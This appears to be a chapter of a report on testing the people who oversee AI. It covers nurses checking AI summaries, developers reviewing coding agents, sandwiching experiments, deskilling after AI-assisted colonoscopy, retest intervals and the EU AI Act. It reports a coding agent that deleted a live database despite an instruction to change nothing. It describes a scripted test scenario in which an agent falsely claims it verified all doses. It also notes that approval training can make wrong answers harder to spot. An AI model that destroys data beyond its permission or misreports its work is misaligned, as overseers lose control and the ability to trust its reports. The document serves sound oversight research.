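| | Hit rate, old screen | *d*′, old screen | Hit rate, new screen | *d*′, new screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nurse | 60% | 1.53 | 80% | 2.12 |
| Dunn | 58% | 1.48 | 81% | 2.16 |
| Ellis | 40% | 1.03 | 55% | 1.41 |
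| Frey | 62% | 1.59 | 60% | 1.53 |

Dunn fails on the old screen, but so does the typical nurse, and both pass on the new one. Sending Dunn on a course would blame her for a fault in the screen. Ellis does worse than her colleagues on both screens. The new screen helps her, but she still needs training or a different job.

Frey is harder to judge. She gained nothing while the typical nurse gained 0.59, but the standard error of one nurse's gain is about 0.31. By luck alone, about one nurse in 25 would differ from the typical gain by as much as she does. The hospital should test her again before concluding that the new screen doesn't suit her.

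This experiment estimates the average gain much more precisely than any one nurse's gain. If nurses' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, it has about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.3. A gain of that size would raise the hit rate from 60% to 71% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

This comparison must include the false-alarm rate. Suppose that, instead of adding links, the hospital put a red warning about AI errors above every summary. The typical hit rate might also rise from 60% to 80%, but with false alarms up from 10% to 24%. *d*′ would still be 1.53. If 20 of 1,000 summaries were wrong, nurses who saw the warning would catch four more errors but raise about 140 more false alarms. With the linked screen, they would catch the same four without the extra false alarms. Planting errors in daily work would show where nurses normally set their criterion on each screen.

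Results for individual errors can help show why nurses missed them. Ten nurses see each summary on the old screen, and ten others see it on the new one. If nine of ten miss an omitted allergy on the old screen and only two of ten miss it on the new one, the old screen probably makes it hard to find. If Ellis misses a wrong dose that the nine others on the same screen caught, the screen is unlikely to be the cause. If all 20 nurses miss an error, a pharmacist should first check that it really is an error.

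## How can people be tested when they oversee agents or work they cannot fully check?

So far the nurse has checked finished summaries, one at a time. An agent is an AI system that plans a task, uses tools such as a database or web browser, and takes many actions by itself before reporting back. Someone who oversees an agent can make a mistake before there is any output to review, for example by giving the agent access it doesn't need.

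*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The data was restored from a backup. The vendor responded by separating live data from development data, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. Testing whether the user could spot a faulty line of code would not have shown whether he could have prevented the deletion.

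### What overseers of agents do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Before a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often breaking the job into small pieces. They could watch the agent work and stop it, but rarely did. They talked most about the last stage, reviewing the result.

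In that review, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed instead of reading, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

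Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not laziness. A tester can use each shortcut to choose which errors to plant. For example, the tester could have an agent depart from the approved plan in one step, or produce code that passes its tests but is still wrong.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks. The small tasks may be why they seldom watched the agents work, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people supervise a job that runs for hours.

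### Errors that pass the automated checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when passing checks are misleading. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

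Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The table shows how much this rate varied by task.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
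| Put a waiting list in order | Used the first request listed for each person, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People's confidence hardly changed from task to task. They rated it 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, and seeing their results halfway through the session didn't significantly lower it. Asking overseers whether they are sure is therefore a nearly useless safeguard.

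Results depend heavily on which defects are chosen. People fixed 63% of the defects in the tag and billing tasks, but only 17% of those in the class-time and attendance tasks. A tester who wrote two versions of an exam without trying out the items first could easily make one far harder than the other. Each participant also encountered only two silent defects, far too few to judge an individual.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

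- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, according to their own ratings.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running it on their own examples.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

People should pass only if their oversight is effective, but a record of what they did helps explain why they failed. In six of the 43 failures, people ran the required check and nothing else. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five, they tested for a specific problem, but not the one that was there. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

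In two-thirds of the failures, people never tested a risk specific to the task. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example might not expose the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal them, because the total should be zero. A course should teach people to make up test cases like this. Telling them to check more would probably just lead to more generic checking.

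In the last four failures, the overseer recognised a defect but couldn't repair it. If her job is only to reject bad work, these should count as successes, which would raise the success rate from 39% to 45%.

Activity was a poor guide to success. People who fixed a defect took nearly twice as long as those who didn't (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but they spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate success from failure. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different defects. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough.

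Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an employer should not assume that a frequent user is a good overseer.

The order of the tasks may also matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. This result is tentative because only six people were in the second situation, but it is a reason not to put an obvious error just before a subtle one in a test. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after people had seen their results. Some of the improvement may be learning, but one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, and people are more likely to suspect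 one in an experiment than at work.

Like the airport data, these results include no false-alarm rate. Every participant also worked on correct code, but the paper doesn't report how often they wrongly changed it, so those who found more defects may just have been more suspicious of all code.

### A worked test for overseeing an agent

A coding test with silent defects tests only how well a person reviews the finished work. In his review of AI literacy measures, Verí found no validated test that covered all the behaviours he considered necessary for controlling an agent throughout a task. These include giving the agent only the permissions it needs, noticing when new evidence makes an approved plan wrong, returning to a known good state after a mistake, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from independent evidence that it has. Some existing measures cover parts of this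 list.

Verí suggests scenarios that change one premise while the agent is working. In an invented example, a hospital is switching to a stronger version of a liquid medicine, and an agent has to update the doses of 60 patients. The old liquid contains 10 mg per ml and the new one 20 mg, so the plan is to halve every volume. The test uses a copy of the records, so no patient is at risk.

| Behaviour | What the tester sets up | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
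|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest permission | The agent asks to edit all patient records | She lets it edit only the dose field for the 60 patients | She limits it to the 60 patients but lets it edit other fields | She grants the request |
| Replanning | After 25 updates, a notice says that the new liquid contains 40 mg per ml | She stops the agent at once and corrects the plan | She notices only at the final review | She never notices |
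| Recovery | The 25 doses are wrong, and a saved copy from before the run is available | She restores the copy and confirms that the old doses are back | She restores the copy without confirming it | She lets the agent continue from the faulty records |
| Evidence of completion | The agent reports that it has updated and verified all 60 doses, but its log shows that it skipped verification for three | She finds the gap and reports the three as unverified | She checks a sample, misses the gap, and reports what she checked | She signs off on the agent's report alone |

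Suppose a candidate scores 2, 0, 2 and 2 on the four behaviours. She has earned 75% of the points, but at work she would have let 60 patients receive twice their intended dose. The hospital should therefore set a separate pass mark for each behaviour, as it would for wrong doses and missing allergies. It could also automatically fail anyone who gives the agent access to every record.

The tester should score the log of the candidate's decisions as well as the final records. A candidate might end with 60 correct doses even though she let the agent edit the whole hospital's records, and a tester who checked only the doses would miss that.

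A live agent might behave differently for each candidate, so the tester should script its actions. Unlike a test with single outputs, a test with an agent can also leave a candidate without a recovery score, because if she never notices the mistake, she never has to recover from it. The tester can solve this by starting each stage from a prepared state. If the recovery stage follows directly, it reveals that something went wrong, but using a different scenario for each stage avoids this.

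To measure false alarms, some versions should contain no problem. The notice might concern another medicine, or the agent's report might be true.

One scenario also gives only one observation of each behaviour. Suppose the hospital uses four scenarios and requires candidates to replan correctly in at least three. Someone who replans correctly 90% of the time has a 95% chance of passing, but someone who does so half the time still has a 31% chance. If each scenario lasts half an hour, achieving this modest certainty takes two hours per person.

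The example leaves out some behaviours on Verí's list, such as keeping several agents from interfering with each other's work. It would also need validation before anyone used it for hiring. He proposes following up on people's later work, which would show whether those who do well allow fewer unauthorised actions and recover better from mistakes.

### Conditions that a test of the person leaves out

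A candidate who stops the agent promptly in a test may be unable to do so at work if she lacks the time or authority. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review and an indicator for each. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. The last column of the table is an inference from the indicators.

| Condition | Indicator | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults caught unaided, measured periodically | The person |
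| Vigilance | Share of planted faults caught over time, and override rate compared with the machine's error rate | The person in normal work |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue | The workplace |
| Information | Decision records with missing entries | The workplace |
| Judgement before seeing the machine's verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record, and how often it disagrees with the machine | The procedure |
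| Independence from the team that builds or runs the system | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | The organisation |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | The person and the workplace |

The halting drill is especially useful for testing people who oversee agents, because an agent can keep doing damage while its overseer works out how to stop it. The hospital could time how long the nurse takes to stop the agent after the pharmacy notice appears. If she decides within ten seconds but needs four minutes to find someone with the right password, more training won't shorten the delay.

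Ghanem also separates operators, who approve individual actions, from supervisors, who set limits in advance and audit a sample of what the agent did. He predicts that when an agent takes very many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one, because people who approve hundreds of actions stop checking properly. Nobody has tested that prediction directly with agents in his framework. If it is right, a hospital with a busy agent should test the nurse less on approving single actions and more on setting limits and choosing what to audit.

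His other proposal helps to show whether planted errors are realistic. He defines a ratio for any pair of a producer and a checker:

*ρ* = (checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors) / (checker's miss rate on errors from an independent source)

Suppose the nurse misses 30% of the errors that a pharmacist planted, but 60% of those the model made. Then *ρ* is 2, and a test based on the pharmacist's errors overstates how well she catches the model's. Ghanem expects a reviewer's *ρ* to be higher if she sees the machine's verdict before recording her own. But *ρ* can't be calculated for work where nobody knows which of the model's outputs are wrong.

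### When the system knows more than the overseer

Researchers study this problem with an experiment called sandwiching. They choose questions on which the model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts, which places its ability between the two. The participants supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that success can be measured by how close the results of non-expert supervision come to those of expert supervision. Researchers can therefore study people who can't check the model's work, while knowing the right answers themselves.

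In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that it helped to cross-examine the model, for instance by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer.

*Confirmation bias*, published three years later by Recchia and colleagues, re-examined the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People could have done well by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy beats either the person or the model alone, but it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can. The lower accuracy after longer exchanges isn't conclusive, since people may have asked more about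 the questions they found hardest.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, that were chosen to be too hard for most of them. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a model that had answered exactly three of them correctly. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

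People did much worse than 71% on the questions the model had got wrong. They answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, or 37.5%, when random guessing would have got about half right. Even 37.5% overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. If only those 40 show real oversight, people managed it for 21% of the errors.

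Showing people the model's arguments for both answers beforehand helped them when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. General reasoning ability only weakly predicted who would do well. Scores on a numeracy test correlated with accuracy at 0.25, and scores on a test of whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer did not correlate with it significantly. But with only four questions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship.

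In a second experiment, people researched a model's long answers online, and some also got guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An employer therefore can't assume that an overseer who spent time researching an answer has verified it.

The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes that a layperson can expose by asking for details. Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers harder for people to spot, because the training rewards any answer that reviewers accept.

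### Do scores carry over to work that nobody can check?

Suppose the nurse does very well on a test of catching errors that a pharmacist can identify, and the hospital then wants her to oversee an agent that proposes treatments no one on the staff can fully evaluate. Her score may still be informative, because looking for contradictions, testing a specific requirement and refusing to accept an agent's word as evidence are habits that don't depend on knowing the answer. In the coding experiment, people's checks became more relevant in the second half even though the tasks were new, but the improvement in relevance by itself could be due to chance.

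There is stronger evidence against relying on skill to carry over to work people cannot fully check. Success varied from 8% to 75% across six short tasks in one programming language, so it would be surprising if skill transferred reliably to different, harder work. Better programmers found more defects, which suggests that people were using knowledge they would lack when the work is beyond their ability. Some of the developers interviewed relied on trust instead of checking when the work was unfamiliar, so even people with good checking habits may abandon them when they need them most.

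A direct test would give the same people work they can check and work they can't. A hospital network could score 100 overseers on ordinary cases, then have them review AI diagnoses that they can't check at the time but that a biopsy later settles. If the two scores correlated at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47. That would show that some skill carries over, but it wouldn't be enough to predict one person's performance. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with cases increasingly far beyond the overseers' knowledge. If the correlation fell from 0.5 on nearly familiar cases to zero on the hardest, a certificate based on ordinary cases would not predict how well someone oversees the hardest ones.

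The overseers would also have to do better than someone who accepted every diagnosis. A group could improve greatly with training and still fall short of that, as the participants who got 71% did.

For some questions, no single expert knows the answer and no later result will settle it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that specialists can often rule out wrong answers to such questions. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but be certain that it isn't a heart condition. The paper uses these judgements to evaluate and train AI systems, but a tester could also use them to assess overseers, by planting diagnoses that a specialist has ruled out and counting how many the overseer rejects.

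The tester can measure a hit rate this way without anyone knowing the right diagnosis, but not a false-alarm rate, because a diagnosis that no specialist has ruled out may still be wrong. To measure false alarms, the tester would have to add cases with known answers, which are probably easier than the ones the hospital needs an overseer for.

Sandwiching also works only where experts can mark the answers. It can show how oversight changes as the model gets further ahead of the non-experts, but any conclusion about models that surpass the best experts is extrapolation. A low score on checkable work is still informative because someone who misses errors that a pharmacist can explain is unlikely to find those that the pharmacist can't. A high score supports letting the nurse oversee more of the same work. For treatments that nobody can evaluate, the hospital would do better to test whether she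 limits what the agent may do, insists on independent evidence and stops the agent when that evidence is missing. A tester can score all three without knowing whether the treatment is right.

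## How long does proficiency last, and does training restore it?

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

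The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. If AI did weaken their unaided detection within three months, an overseer's test result from before they started working with AI could soon be out of date.

### Did the doctors lose skill?

The adenoma detection rate is the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma. The hit rate, meaning the share of patients with an adenoma in whom doctors found one, is unknown because nobody knows how many patients had one. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors found adenomas in 71% of those patients before and 56% after. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to 31.5%, the doctors could have found adenomas in 71% of those patients both times.

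The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are more common in older people. Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection after AI arrived when they adjusted for age and sex. However, they adjusted for patients' age only by whether they were under 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some differences between the patients before and after AI probably remained.

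The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The true increase may have been larger, since the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments on Science Media Centre Spain's site that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The study had no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to test this suggestion.

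Chance may also explain some of the decline. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised their early results.

Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. An earlier randomised trial of the same device found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, so the rate should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had become worse at detection, even with AI, or something else lowered detection on all days. If the doctors lost skill, studies that compare people with and without AI can overstate its benefit, because the people working without it may already be worse than they used to be.

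Replies to the study disagreed about what the fall would mean even if AI caused it. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may put less effort into a task that AI does reliably and more into others, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They thought this would become unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

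A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate was not clearly different from their starting rate.

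These results are less reassuring than they look. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. AI had not clearly improved these doctors' detection, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they had little reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using AI. That wouldn't help a nurse whose automated checker fails one afternoon, because her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

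But a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline over three years in AI-free examinations at a centre that was still using AI for other examinations. It compared matched groups of 2,356 patients examined with and without AI. Doctors with high detection rates at the start even improved without it. Ordinary experience over three years could have offset a loss, so this study doesn't settle the question either. The colonoscopy evidence is a good reason to test unaided skill, but it doesn't justify assuming that skill has fallen by any particular amount.

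### Learning with AI, and flying without it

Someone who has always worked with AI may never have learned to do the work without it. *How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, the experiment showed that AI help can affect learning, and that the effect depends on how people use it. Because the experiment studied people acquiring a new skill, it is not evidence about how people lose an old one.

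People who train with AI don't necessarily end up less skilled than those who train conventionally. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed colonoscopies better than those who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors. A hospital can't infer a new nurse's unaided skill from how she trained, so it should test her without the AI checker before relying on her as a fallback.

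Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their control-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a concern for people who check AI outputs, because their work is almost entirely cognitive. An older review of skill retention also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

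Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots who choose to fly manually may be better at it to begin with, so this doesn't prove that practice preserved their skill. But it suggests that an employer should ask when an overseer last did the work unaided, not just how many years of experience she has.

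### What professions that retest people count

Some US regulators already set rules for keeping up skills. The table follows Gan and Gan's summary of the federal regulations for nuclear reactor operators (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59) and airline pilots (14 CFR 121.439). The right-hand column is an inference.

| Who | What the rule requires | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators who want to keep active status | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | Whether anything went wrong on those shifts, and how well they handled it |
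| Reactor operators who fall short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before they resume | Whether 40 hours restored their skill |
| All licensed reactor operators | An annual operating test, and annual practice of specified abnormal events | How quickly skill fades between tests, and how they would handle events not on the list |
| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days | How much of the flight they flew manually, and how well |

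The annual operating test is the only one of these requirements that measures performance. The others count activity, which is easier to record but can have little to do with the skill that matters. A nurse could spend 56 hours a quarter approving summaries that an automated checker had already corrected, and get no practice at finding errors herself.

US aviation shows how easily the relevant practice can go unrecorded. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and could not easily determine how often they did it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites pilots as an example of people who "must regularly fly without autopilot", but the FAA only recommended manual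 flying in 2013, and the 90-day rule counts only takeoffs and landings.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch, not on hours. For the nurse, that could mean checking one batch of summaries a week with the checker off. If some of the summaries contained planted errors, the session would both give the nurse practice and measure the share of errors caught.

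### Why a better checker can leave weaker skill

A hospital may stop paying for that hour if its checker becomes very good. In Gan and Gan's simulation, described earlier, the organisation with the best checker catches the fewest errors when that checker first fails (21.5%, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the worst) because of this decision. These figures are simulated, assuming a 15% loss of skill per period, not measured in real staff.

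This is because extra evidence helps less when someone already has plenty. In the model, skill is the unaided *d*′² that training adds. Suppose the staff start with no training and then gain one unit of skill, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

| Condition | Errors caught with no trained skill | Errors caught with one unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Best checker working | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Worst checker working | 47% | 59% |
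| Checker out of order | 13% | 30% |

One unit of skill means three more errors caught in a thousand with the best checker, but more than a hundred with the worst. A manager who minimises total costs will therefore pay for much less practice when the checker is better, even if he foresees what will happen in an outage. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice entirely and keeps only 0.48 units of skill, compared with 5.12 for the one with the worst.

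Skill can fall even when the manager is careful, but he will let it fall further if somebody else bears most of the harm. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors catches 50% of them at the start of an outage, while one that bears 30% of the harm catches 23%.

A minimum standard can prevent this. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during an outage. This adds nothing to the combined cost of upkeep and errors for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill, but adds about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the errors are and whether the hospital could stop using the summaries until the checker is back.

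This argument depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, for instance by raising possibilities that only an expert can assess. A better tool of that kind could give the hospital a reason to train its staff more.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining staff after an outage begins doesn't protect the patients whose summaries they check before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an invented case. The job always requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first makes a difference four periods after the outage starts.

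If the staff start with exactly 1, they meet the requirement in the first period but have only 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

With this reserve, their skill falls from 1.372 to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1.000, just before the new training takes effect. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to take effect, the starting skill must be at least the requirement divided by *q*^(*L* − 1).

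The reserve is easier to use as a pass mark when it is expressed as a hit rate. Suppose the hospital needs its nurses to catch 50% of errors in an outage, with 5% false alarms. If untrained people have a *d*′² of 0.25, as in the simulation, nurses have to catch about 60% at the start to still catch 50% in the fourth period. If the hospital set its pass mark at 50%, nurses who only just passed would fall below the standard as soon as they lost any skill.

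The hospital needs a smaller reserve if trained staff are already due to arrive, or if checking summaries by hand during the outage keeps the nurses in practice. It could also ask the nurses to flag summaries more readily until the checker is back. In the simulation, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker.

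### Does training help?

The right training depends on whether a nurse lacks the skill to find errors or has it but defers to the checker. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, which would help tell these two problems apart. They also recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with AI switched off.

There is some evidence that practice builds skill. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. But learning a skill is different from regaining one after months of working with AI. None of the colonoscopy studies tested retraining. The Norwegian trial comes closest because its doctors went back to unaided work, but it found no clear loss of skill for them to recover from.

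Training has been less effective against automation bias. According to Gan and Gan, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it, even among experts. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Instructions that specify what evidence to look for may work better than a general warning to be careful. Duolingo's proctors rejected more fake alerts once their guidelines specified this evidence. But Duolingo didn't assign proctors to the old or new guidelines at random, and the proctors may just have become more sceptical of every alert.

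*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which makes people more aware of their own thinking, leads them to hand less of that thinking over to AI assistants. This could help preserve skill, but someone who does more of her own thinking may still miss the same errors. A hospital should judge a training course by whether nurses catch more errors in new summaries several weeks later without raising more false alarms.

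Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could separate the effect of the checker from the effect of training. An organisation would give the checker to its teams in random order, so that at any time some had used it for longer than others. It would regularly test all the teams with the checker switched off, and would choose at random which teams got extra training. If unaided detection fell only in teams without the training, that would be good evidence that the checker weakens skill and that training can prevent this.

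### How to set a retest interval

The reserve calculation also suggests how long a test result should remain valid. Let *y* be a nurse's skill on the day of the test, *K* the minimum the job requires, and *q* the share of skill that survives each month without practice. After *n* months she has *y* × *qⁿ* left, so she stays above the minimum for

*n* = ln(*y*/*K*) / ln(1/*q*) months

Suppose the hospital requires an unaided hit rate of 70% with 5% false alarms, and the nurse scores 85% with 5% false alarms. With the same baseline for untrained people as before, *K* is 4.46 and *y* is 6.94. The middle column of the table uses the *d*′ calculated from her score. Luck can affect her score on a test of 100 wrong and 100 correct summaries, so the right-hand column uses a lower *d*′, which her true value has about a 95% chance of exceeding.

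| Skill lost per month | Months until she falls below 70%, score at face value | Months, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.9 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 0.7 |

At a 5% monthly loss, the hospital could wait more than eight months before retesting her if it knew her skill exactly, but only six weeks if it wanted to be fairly sure. A larger test can therefore be better than frequent small ones. With 400 correct summaries instead of 100, the hospital could wait 3.7 months and be equally sure.

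The hospital also has to decide what happens to a nurse who fails. If she stops checking summaries unaided until she passes again, the intervals in the table apply. If she has to keep checking them while she retrains, and the training takes four months to take effect, the hospital should test her three months earlier. For a 5% loss with the score taken at face value, this shortens the interval to between five and six months. Most of the cautious intervals are too short to allow earlier testing, so in those cases the hospital needs a larger reserve of skill or somebody to cover for her.

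The biggest unknown is how fast people who check AI outputs lose proficiency, because nobody has measured it. A hospital could estimate its own rate by retesting nurses after different periods with little unaided practice. If their average skill fell from 6.0 to 4.4 units in six months, they would have kept 73% of it, losing about 5% a month. The hospital would have to pool results from many nurses, because the error in a single test can be larger than the loss itself. In Gan and Gan's example, skill falls by 0.37 units in one period without practice, while the standard error of a single test of 200 cases is about 0.8 units.

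Comparing each nurse's new score with her old one can also exaggerate the loss. Someone who was lucky on the first test will probably score lower on the second even if her skill hasn't changed. A hospital that retested only its highest scorers would see a decline for this reason alone, so it should retest everyone. When estimating the survival rate, Gan and Gan split each test in half and use one half to correct for luck in the other.

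Until a hospital has such data, it could start with a short interval and lengthen it if scores don't fall. The formula assumes that people lose the same share of their skill every month, but they may lose most of it early, so some of the first retests should come within weeks. Regular unaided practice would justify a longer interval. A nurse returning from a long absence should be tested before resuming unaided checking, and nurses should also be retested when a new model makes different errors.

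## Does the law require overseers to be tested, and should it?

The European Union has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI, in its AI Act of 2024. None of the Act's provisions on oversight or AI literacy requires anyone to measure an overseer's skill. Several other countries, including Argentina and South Africa, also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but their rules are less specific, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

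The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medicine, education, hiring and credit scoring. These duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it.

### What the AI Act requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. But the chest X-ray experiment described earlier showed that being aware of a bias doesn't mean resisting it.

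A provider could therefore satisfy everything on this list and still sell a tool whose overseers miss most of its errors. The best legal argument for testing probably rests on the word "effectively". If trained nurses catch only 10% of planted errors on a new screen, the provider will struggle to argue that the design allows effective oversight. However, the article doesn't define the word or set a numerical threshold for it.

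The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Necessary" implies a minimum, but the Act doesn't set one. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

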